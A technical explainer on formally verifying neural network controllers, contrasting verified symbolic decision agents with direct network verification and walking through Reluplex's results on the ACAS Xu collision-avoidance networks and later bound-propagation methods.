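# Formally verifying neural network controllers directly, without a separate symbolic decision layer

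## Two places to put the proof: a symbolic layer or the network

Formal verification of neural network controllers uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network will do when it steers a physical machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. The network's behaviour comes from training, not from rules an engineer wrote, so nobody can read it and see why it is safe. Some researchers therefore keep the important decisions out of the network, write them as a small program of explicit rules, and prove properties of that program. Others prove properties of the network itself. "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" took this second approach in 2017.

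A car that keeps its distance from the car ahead is enough to introduce the parts. A policy is a function from what a system observes to what it does. Here it takes in the gap and the speeds, and it returns an acceleration. A policy that computes commands for a physical system is a controller, and the physical system, described by equations of motion, is the plant. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use about the simplest plant possible for this case. The car ahead drives at constant speed. With $p$ for the gap and $c$ for the closing speed, the equations are

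$$p' = -c, \qquad c' = a, \qquad -B \le a \le A,$$

where $a$ is the follower's acceleration, $B$ its hardest braking and $A$ its strongest acceleration. The controller chooses a new $a$ at least once every $T$ seconds, and the requirement is that $p$ stays above zero. Networks for this job can be small. A standard test case, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) also uses, has five layers of 20 units and five inputs: a set speed, a desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed.

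A test runs this car from one gap and one speed. Gap and speed vary continuously, so even a million tests leave some starting points untried, whereas a proof covers every starting point in a stated range. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, argues for using both tests and proofs. Formal methods can check a model exhaustively, but the model may differ from the real road. Simple tests can also find many bugs. In one robot study that Luckcuck cites, a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in field tests. But tests tend to miss rare cases. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship through wind, and it performed very well on average. Their verifier then showed that the network was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

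### A verified agent above an unverified controller

Much of the work on the symbolic approach comes from a group around Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, computer scientists then at the University of Liverpool. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a machine in layers, with hardware at the bottom, continuous control in the middle and a decision-maker on top. In an unmanned aircraft, the middle layer is the autopilot, which can fly to a destination without help. The decision-maker acts only when the destination has to change or something goes wrong. The paper assigns physical tests to the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation to the control layer, and formal verification to the decision-maker. Its diagram places neural networks in the middle layer, so the formal proof does not cover them.

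The decision-maker is a "rational agent", a program built from data structures called beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a statement the program currently stores as true, and a goal is a statement it has instructions to make true. A plan is a rule that lists the steps to take when some event occurs and certain beliefs hold. The group writes its agents in a language called Gwendolen and verifies them with AJPF, a model checker, which checks every possible execution of a program against a logical requirement. AJPF needs no detailed model of the outside world because, wherever a piece of sensor information could arrive, it explores both the case where the information arrives and the case where it does not.

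Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied this to adaptive cruise control. Their agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit. It accelerates when it holds the belief "safe" and the driver is touching neither pedal, and it brakes when "safe" disappears. Four pieces of information can reach it: that the gap is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. The model checker tried them in all combinations, including the odd one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, and proved

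$$\Box(\mathbf{A}_{car}\,\mathit{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{car}\,\mathit{safe}).$$

In words, whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. A second agent followed the lane rules of the UK Highway Code, and the group proved that it changes lane only when it believes the change is safe.

A separate calculation derives the belief "safe" from the two cars' positions, speeds and braking limits, and the reaction time. Loos, Platzer and Nistor had already proved that cars that respect this condition do not collide. Dennis and colleagues assume that the calculation is correct and prove that the agent's extra goals and traffic rules never lead it to break the condition. If a faulty radar overestimated the gap, the car could accelerate into the one ahead and their theorem would still be true.

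The group chose this limit because of difficulties that any proof about the network must also address.

- Neural networks can act autonomously, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider the reasons for their actions "often quite opaque". For software that makes its own decisions, they want to establish why it chose an action as well as what it did and when.
- Nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove for certain what an action will bring about. The group therefore replaces the requirement "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The guarantee covers decisions and not their effects.
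- The agent's choices are discrete. It seldom acts on the exact value of a sensor, only on an alert that some threshold has been crossed, and a tool can search a finite set of such cases. The states of the continuous dynamics are typically infinite in number.
- Safety cases for aircraft usually take for granted that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. With an explicit agent, a checker can examine the corresponding assumption. It can also separate a machine that chose a danger it had on record from one that had wrong information.

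There is also an engineering reason. The older method puts decisions and dynamics into a single model, a hybrid automaton, and Dennis and colleagues argue that such models scale badly as the decision logic grows. AJPF also checks the program that will run, while the older tools check a model of it. But checking the program is slow. One check of a satellite agent that had to handle thruster failures went through 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes, and Dennis and colleagues call the slowness their most urgent problem.

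A later project on platoons, in which cars follow a lead vehicle at a spacing of about five metres, shows most clearly how much falls outside the proof. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) verified the agents that decide when a car may join or leave. One requirement is that automatic steering starts only once the joining car is close enough to the one ahead. They did not formally verify the vehicle control systems, including distance keeping, reasoning that such controllers are standard and that control engineers have their own mathematics for them. That is a fair reason for the conventional feedback loop they used, but a trained network in the same position does not come with that body of analysis.

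Later papers from the same circle turn the division into general advice. Luckcuck recommends symbolic programs for a system's executive decisions and machine learning only for functions that suit it, such as classifying camera images. He also recommends placing a "governor" between a learned component and the rest of the system to block any output outside a permitted range. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies the same split to a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) further divides the decision-maker into a layer that follows rules and another that reasons about when to break them, for example by driving on the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. Low-level reactions again have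 their own layer.

### Proving the property of the network

The alternative is to verify the trained network itself, with its weights fixed. This means proving that the network and a model of the plant, running together from any state in a given starting set, never enter a forbidden state, such as one in which the gap is zero. If the proof succeeds, the safety claim does not need a separate decision program, though designers might still want one for other purposes.

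Most verification tools work on feedforward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through a sequence of layers without loops. As *SART* (2026) defines them, a network with $L$ layers starts from the input $a^{(0)} = x$ and computes, for each hidden layer $\ell = 1, \dots, L-1$,

$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \max(z^{(\ell)}, 0).$$

The last layer applies only a linear step, $f(x) = W^{(L)} a^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$. Training sets the weights $W$ and the biases $b$. The ReLU function, $\max(z, 0)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, we can reduce the whole network to a single linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But even the small cruise-control network has 100 ReLUs, which allows up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{30}$. Many of these patterns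 can never occur, but a verifier has to determine which ones.

A verifier usually checks whether any input $x$ in a region $\mathcal{X}$ gives an output $f(x)$ in a region $\mathcal{Y}$ of undesired outputs, which is how *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) states the problem. For the car, $\mathcal{X}$ might be all inputs where the gap is below 20 metres and shrinking, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every command weaker than full braking. If no such $x$ exists, the network commands full braking everywhere in $\mathcal{X}$.

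A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answered "not proved" would be sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) classifies the common methods by soundness and completeness. Fast methods that propagate bounds through the layers are sound but not necessarily complete, while methods that pass the network to an exact solver are generally claimed to be both.

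The braking question concerns the network alone, so it is an open-loop property, which states that inputs in one region give outputs in another. A closed-loop property, such as "the cars never touch", concerns the network and the plant running together over time. Each command changes the gap and the speed, which become the network's next input. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes closed-loop verification as often the harder of the two. One common strategy unrolls the loop and follows many successive executions of the network and the physics between them. These proofs hold only for a limited time, and Teuber and colleagues object that a cruise controller's safety should not depend on the length of the trip.

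### Why an open-loop proof does not rule out a crash

Suppose a sound verifier has proved that the network commands full braking whenever the gap is below 20 metres and the car is closing in. Let full braking be $B = 6$ metres per second squared. A car that closes at speed $c$ needs $c^2/2B$ metres to lose that speed. At 20 metres per second this is 33 metres, so a car that begins to brake at 20 metres hits the one ahead at almost 13 metres per second, even though the network satisfies the proved property.

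At 15 metres per second the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it would stop in time if it began braking at a gap of 20 metres. But the controller runs only at intervals, say every tenth of a second. If it runs when the gap is exactly 20 metres, the property does not yet apply and the network may let the car coast. By the next run the gap is 18.5 metres, and the cars collide at a little under 2 metres per second. On a wet road, with half the braking power, the car would need 37.5 metres to stop, even with the same network and the same proved property. The open-loop statement includes none of these facts about speed, timing and brakes.

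Experiments show the same dependence. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) used a linear model of the car to train a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units each. The network did quite well with that model but was markedly less safe with a nonlinear one. The result also varied with the speed of the lead car. For starting speeds between 24 and 25 metres per second, the gap dropped below the required distance at some control steps.

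An open-loop proof can still carry the argument if the property comes from an analysis of the plant. In the example, let the network choose only between coasting and full braking, and require it to brake whenever

$$p \le \frac{c^2}{2B} + cT.$$

The car coasts only if the gap is larger than this, so after at most $T$ seconds the gap is still larger than the braking distance $c^2/2B$. If the car brakes, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays the same. A car that starts with a gap larger than its braking distance therefore keeps the gap larger, however long the trip. At 15 metres per second the rule requires braking from 20.25 metres, so the 20-metre property was a quarter of a metre too short.

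Teuber and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They start with a control envelope, which specifies the commands allowed in each state, and a proof that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. From these they derive an open-loop property, which requires the network's output to be allowed by the envelope in every state the proof covers. If a sound verifier proves that the network has this property, the safety guarantee applies to the network and plant together. The envelope is used only in the proof, and the car runs the network alone. The derived conditions usually contain products and squares, as the one above does, but existing verifiers accepted only linear constraints, so the group built an extension to handle them. For the group's cruise-control networks, the extended tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove the property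 or list every region where it fails.

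## How Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, tools for checking open-loop properties of neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver for ReLU networks and tested it on 300-unit networks from a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. These networks decide whether an aircraft should leave its course and which way it should turn. The symbolic approach would write this decision as explicit rules.

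### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities:

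- the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, the "intruder"
- the direction $\theta$ in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading $\psi$, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed $v_{own}$
- the intruder's speed $v_{int}$
- the time $\tau$ until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

The designers used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in advance for a large grid of situations. The resulting table has five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers, and takes up over 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this table had already been reduced from one 180 times larger. Getting new computer hardware certified for aircraft is slow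 and expensive, so they wanted a version that would run on older equipment, and they estimated that one under 120 MB would be small enough.

They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. A single large network needed only 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. So they divided the situations into 45 groups, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$ from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a small network for each group. The 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB and run about as fast as the table. Each has five inputs, the quantities that remain once $\tau$ and the previous advisory are fixed, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The ones that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. (Julian and colleagues use the opposite sign, so in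 their paper the highest score wins.)

The copy is close but not exact. The single large network preferred a different advisory from the table in about 2% of the situations on the grid. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of small networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. An earlier set had 1.85, and two changes to the training brought the rate down. Julian and colleagues name Reluplex as a possible way to get the guarantee that simulations cannot give. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who helped build the networks, also co-authored the Reluplex paper.

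### A property as a search for a violating input

Like other verifiers, Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the property. The third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is a good example. It concerns an intruder that is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and it requires that the network does not output "clear of conflict". The input region, in feet, radians and feet per second, is

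$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{own} \ge 980, \quad v_{int} \ge 960.$$

The network breaks the property if "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score somewhere in this region, so the search adds the condition $y_{COC} \le y_i$ for each of the four turns $i$. The solver now has linear inequalities for the inputs and outputs, linear equations for the weights and biases, and 300 equations of the form $f = \max(0, b)$ for the ReLUs. If some set of values satisfies all of these, the solver returns SAT ("satisfiable"), and the values describe an encounter in which the network gives the wrong advice. If none does, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds.

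Some properties need more than one search. Property 5, for example, requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. The network violates it if any of the other four scores is lower, and each of these cases can be a separate search.

As with the cruise-control network, the difficulty comes from the on-off patterns of the ReLUs. A ReLU is either active, so that $f = b$ and $b \ge 0$, or inactive, so that $f = 0$ and $b \le 0$. A naive solver solves a separate linear problem for each combination of these states. That makes $2^n$ problems for $n$ ReLUs, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues report that solvers also run into this growth in practice, which restricts the naive method to very small networks.

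### Why some networks will always be hard

A cleverer method may avoid most of these cases for a particular network, but probably not for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-complete problems that quickly in all cases.

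The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to find true-or-false values that make every clause true. Here is a small example with four variables:

$$(A \vee \neg B \vee C) \wedge (\neg A \vee B \vee D) \wedge (\neg B \vee \neg C \vee \neg D).$$

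The corresponding network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes the negation of $x$ as $1 - x$, and for each clause with values $q_1, q_2, q_3$ it computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three values is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last layer adds these results. The network can output 3 only if some choice of inputs makes all three clauses true, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

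But network inputs are real numbers, and the translation works only if each input is close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network to enforce this, but Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that it does not work. The added piece computes $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ for a small number $\epsilon$ and requires a result between 0 and $\epsilon$. An input of ½ gives 0 and passes. If every input is ½, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a formula that has no solution. Sälzer and Lange's replacement uses two ReLUs to compute $|x - ½| - ½$ and requires the result to be 0, which only inputs of 0 and 1 satisfy.

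Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a computer can check solutions quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed to check a violating input by running the network on it, but did not show that whenever violating inputs exist, at least one has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead treat the on-off pattern of the ReLUs as the solution to check. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear problem, which a computer can solve quickly, and the missing limit on the number of digits also follows from this. So the theorem holds, although the original proof did not establish it.

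Verifying even very simple networks is hard in this sense. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and layers only four ReLUs wide, so having just five inputs does not by itself make the ACAS Xu networks easy to verify. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), no method's running time can grow much more slowly with the number of inputs than that of brute-force enumeration, so practical tools need heuristics.

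*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the complementary problem, proving that a property holds for every input, is coNP-complete. This means anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every true property.

These theorems describe the worst case, and their proofs use artificial networks that encode logic puzzles, so they don't establish how hard a trained network will be to verify. Katz and colleagues were betting that the ACAS Xu networks would be much easier than the worst case.

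### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", delays deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. *DeepSafe* (2017), which uses Reluplex to look for regions where a network's classification is stable, describes it as solving the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLU constraints lazily.

The simplex method is a standard way to solve linear problems. It gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It also keeps a set of equations, called the tableau, that express some variables (called basic) in terms of the others (non-basic). The current values always satisfy the equations, but they may violate the bounds, and the method repairs these violations one at a time.

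- If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the method changes its value and recalculates the basic variables. This is an update.
- If a basic variable is out of bounds, the method cannot change it directly, because an equation determines its value. It first rearranges that equation so that the variable trades places with a non-basic one that still has room to move. This is a pivot, and an update can then follow.
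- If no variable in the equation has room to move in the right direction, the problem has no solution.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, $b$ for its input and $f$ for its output. The solver stores the constraint $f = \max(0, b)$ separately from the tableau. During the search, the values of $b$ and $f$ may violate this constraint, just as variables may be out of bounds. Once all the bounds hold, the solver picks a ReLU that violates its constraint and repairs it by setting either $f$ to $\max(0, b)$ or $b$ to $f$. If this pushes other variables out of bounds, the solver returns to the simplex steps.

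Repairs can undo each other indefinitely, so the solver counts the repairs to each ReLU. After five, it splits the problem into one case with $b \ge 0$ and one with $b \le 0$. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that five was a good limit. In the worst case the solver splits on every ReLU, which leaves only linear problems, so the search always finishes. Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete, but their program uses floating-point arithmetic, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

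Much of the speed comes from tightening bounds. If the tableau contains the equation $x = \sum_j c_j x_j$, then $x$ can be no larger than

$$\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, u(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, l(x_j),$$

where $u$ and $l$ are the current upper and lower bounds. If this number is below the old upper bound of $x$, it becomes the new one, and a similar rule raises lower bounds. Tighter bounds on one variable often lead to tighter bounds on others. If the bounds show that $b$ is always positive, the ReLU must be active, and if they show that $b$ is always negative, it must be inactive. Either way, the solver no longer has to split on it. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightened bounds had settled all the rest.

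The bounds can also contradict each other, with a lower bound above an upper one. The current case then has no solution, and the solver backs out of it. Suppose it has made eight splits, one inside the other, and traces the contradiction to the fifth. It can then drop the eighth, seventh and sixth together, without trying their other halves. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver combines a search through logical cases with a specialised procedure for something else, here arithmetic with ReLUs.)

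### A small example, step by step

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input $x$, two ReLUs and one output $y$. The first ReLU receives $x$, the second receives $-x$, and the output is the sum of the two:

$$b_1 = x, \qquad b_2 = -x, \qquad y = f_1 + f_2.$$

The Reluplex paper describes the example network's output as always identical to its input. But the network's equations give $y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, which is $|x|$, so the two are equal only when $x$ is not negative. This error does not affect the example, where the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

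To put the equations into simplex form, the solver introduces three extra variables and fixes their bounds at zero:

$$a_1 = b_1 - x, \qquad a_2 = b_2 + x, \qquad a_3 = y - f_1 - f_2.$$

At the start, all variables are 0, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are basic. The only violated constraint is that $y$ must be at least 0.5.

1. The solver raises $y$ to 0.5. This makes $a_3$ equal to 0.5, which is out of bounds.
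2. It pivots $a_3$ with $f_1$, so that the third equation becomes $f_1 = y - f_2 - a_3$, and sets $a_3$ back to 0. Now $f_1$ is 0.5. All bounds hold, but the first ReLU is broken, because its input is 0 and its output is 0.5.
3. It repairs the ReLU by raising $b_1$ to 0.5. This makes $a_1$ equal to 0.5.
4. It pivots $a_1$ with $x$, which gives $x = b_1 - a_1$, and sets $a_1$ back to 0. Now $x$ is 0.5. Since $a_2$ depends on $x$, it rises to 0.5 as well.
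5. It pivots $a_2$ with $b_2$ and sets $a_2$ back to 0, which makes $b_2$ equal to −0.5.

| After step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
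| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every bound holds. Both ReLUs are also correct, since the second has input −0.5 and output 0. The answer is SAT, with $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.5$. The naive method might have checked all four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but Reluplex found this solution without splitting.

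To prove that no solution exists, Reluplex has to rule out every case. Suppose we ask whether the same network can output 1.5 or more for an input between −1 and 1. The bounds alone don't rule this out. They put both $b_1$ and $b_2$ between −1 and 1, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ could each be as large as 1, and $y$ as large as 2. Reluplex can then split on the first ReLU. If it is active, $x$ is at least 0, so $b_2$ is at most 0 and the second ReLU outputs 0. Then $y$ equals $f_1$, which is at most 1. If the first ReLU is inactive, it outputs 0, so $y$ equals $f_2$, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict $y \ge 1.5$, so the answer is UNSAT. Splitting on one ReLU also determined the state of the other, an effect that Katz and colleagues saw on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks.

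### What happened on the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the networks. Each problem was to determine whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and each solver had four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under 10 seconds each and the other in 93 seconds. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices and MathSat, also SMT solvers, solved two each, and MathSat needed over half an hour for one and almost three hours for the other. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programming, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones where it could not avoid splitting into cases.

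All eight questions had the answer SAT, so this comparison measures how quickly the solvers find an example, not how well they prove that none exists, which is necessary for proving a safety property. The ten properties are a better test of that, but Katz and colleagues ran only Reluplex on them. Each time below is the total for all the networks in its row.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours | Splits |
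|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved on 1 network | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| | | violated on 35 networks | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3 | Intruder close, directly ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 networks | 7.8 | 52,080 |
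| 4 | Intruder close, directly ahead and flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 networks | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 network | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 network | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on 1 network | | |
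| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated on 1 network | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | proved on 1 network | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 network | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex was tested on 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved the property in 130 cases, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The trained networks were easier to verify than the worst case, as hoped. A proof of property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network on average, far fewer than $2^{300}$. The deepest nesting of splits within a single branch was 69, well short of all 300 ReLUs.

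Verification was still slow. Property 4 took about five minutes per network, but property 1 took nearly three hours, and property 6 took two days for a single network. Later solvers are much faster on these networks. Much of the difference in time between properties probably comes from the size of the input region. Properties 3 and 4 cover narrow regions, while property 7 covers distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, every direction and heading, and the full range of speeds. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 to this large region and to the particular network.

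Another of their experiments shows the effect of the input region's size more directly. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked whether the advisory could change if every input quantity moved by at most $\delta$. If it cannot, the network is called locally robust at that input. For one input, proving this took 6 seconds with $\delta = 0.01$, 221 seconds with $\delta = 0.025$ and just over four hours with $\delta = 0.1$. For another, the solver found a change of advisory within $\delta = 0.05$ and proved that none exists within $\delta = 0.025$. A global version of the property covers all inputs at once. Checking it involves comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues managed to prove it only for small networks.

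The violations of property 2 show how much a verification result depends on the specification. The property covers an intruder more than 55,900 feet away that flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. It seems reasonable to require that "clear of conflict" not score worst of the five advisories here, but on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, it sometimes does. They decided that this was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory and all 36 belong to situations where that advisory was a turn. This explanation seems incomplete, because a violation requires all four turns to score better than "clear of conflict" and only one of them can be the previous advisory. The engineers concluded that the requirement was wrong and the networks were fine only after the solver had shown what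 the networks do.

Property 8 did not hold. The solver found an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues treated the network as wrong and planned to retrain it.

### What the ten properties establish about collisions

The ten properties are open-loop, so none of them states that two aircraft stay apart. The proofs use actual distances and speeds, unlike the proof about the cruise-control agent's beliefs, but both cover only what the controller decides, not what happens afterward.

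Property 3 covers the situation closest to a collision. The aircraft and the intruder are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even if the aircraft immediately starts a strong turn, it moves only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out the gross error of reporting no conflict just before a head-on collision. But if the two are at the same height by then, good advice comes too late. The advice given about 20 or 30 seconds earlier matters more, and property 3 does not cover it.

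In property 4, the aircraft is catching up with a slower intruder and has more time, between three and nine seconds at the speeds in question. However, both properties exclude only "clear of conflict", so a network that always turned towards the intruder would satisfy them. Properties 5 and 9 specify the direction of the turn, but each covers only one of the 45 networks.

The regions are also small. If we take the ranges in property 7 as a network's full input space, the region of property 3 is about one part in 40 million of it. That figure exaggerates the problem, since in most of the space the aircraft are far apart or flying away from each other and little can go wrong. But the ten properties leave out most of the situations in which a collision is still avoidable and the choice of turn matters.

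The advisory that the aircraft receives also depends on steps outside the network. Julian and colleagues explain that, because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several possible states of the encounter at once. It computes the scores for each state, takes a weighted average and picks the best advisory. A property that holds for every state can fail for the average. Suppose two states are equally likely and the lowest score is best. In the first, "left" scores 0, "clear of conflict" 1 and "right" 3. In the second, "right" scores 0, "clear of conflict" 1 and "left" 3. "Clear of conflict" is not the best option in either state, but it averages 1 and each turn averages 1.5, so the system would choose it. The system also adjusts the scores by fixed rules before it chooses, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. A proof about the advisory would have to cover these steps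 as well as the network.

Proving that the networks match the table exactly would not be enough to show that they are safe, either. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table itself allowed a near mid-air collision in about 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters. Some of these cases may be unavoidable, because the simulations include sensor noise and intruders on many different paths, but they show that the table is not a specification of safety.

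Proving that the aircraft stay apart would require following an encounter over time, because the aircraft turns, the intruder may turn too, and each new advisory determines which of the 45 networks produces the next one. Katz and colleagues left this to future work. They suggested combining Reluplex with an earlier analysis of an ACAS X lookup table. That analysis used a model of the aircraft's motion to look for regions where collisions cannot occur.

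## Bound propagation and branch and bound

Reluplex spent about 244 hours on the ACAS Xu problems it solved and ran out of time on five more. In July 2026, at the annual competition VNN-COMP, three newer verifiers each solved all of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The competition's ACAS Xu set contains 186 problems: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. According to the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the property holds in 139 of the 186 problems and fails in the other 47.

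The newer verifiers do not repair violated constraints one at a time, as Reluplex does. They calculate bounds on what the network can output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they divide the problem into cases and calculate new bounds for each case. This is called branch and bound. The small network from the Reluplex example is enough to show how it works:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

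The task is to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 1, and Reluplex can prove the property by splitting on one ReLU.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, layer by layer from input to output. For the linear steps, it uses the same rule that Reluplex uses to tighten its bounds. A ReLU then turns the range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$. The method has no other steps, and it takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

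In the example used for Reluplex, the bounds alone put $y$ between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove a limit of 1.5. The calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, but $y$ could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at the same time. This error builds up in a deep network because each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before.

### Linear bounds

A better method, called CROWN, keeps track of how each number depends on the input. It can do this exactly for the linear steps, and it replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above the function and one below. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the lines are

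$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at $l$ and $u$. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. A ReLU whose input range includes both signs is "unstable", and only unstable ReLUs loosen the bounds.

In the example, both ReLUs have $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

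$$y \;\le\; \frac{x + 1}{2} + \frac{-x + 1}{2} = 1.$$

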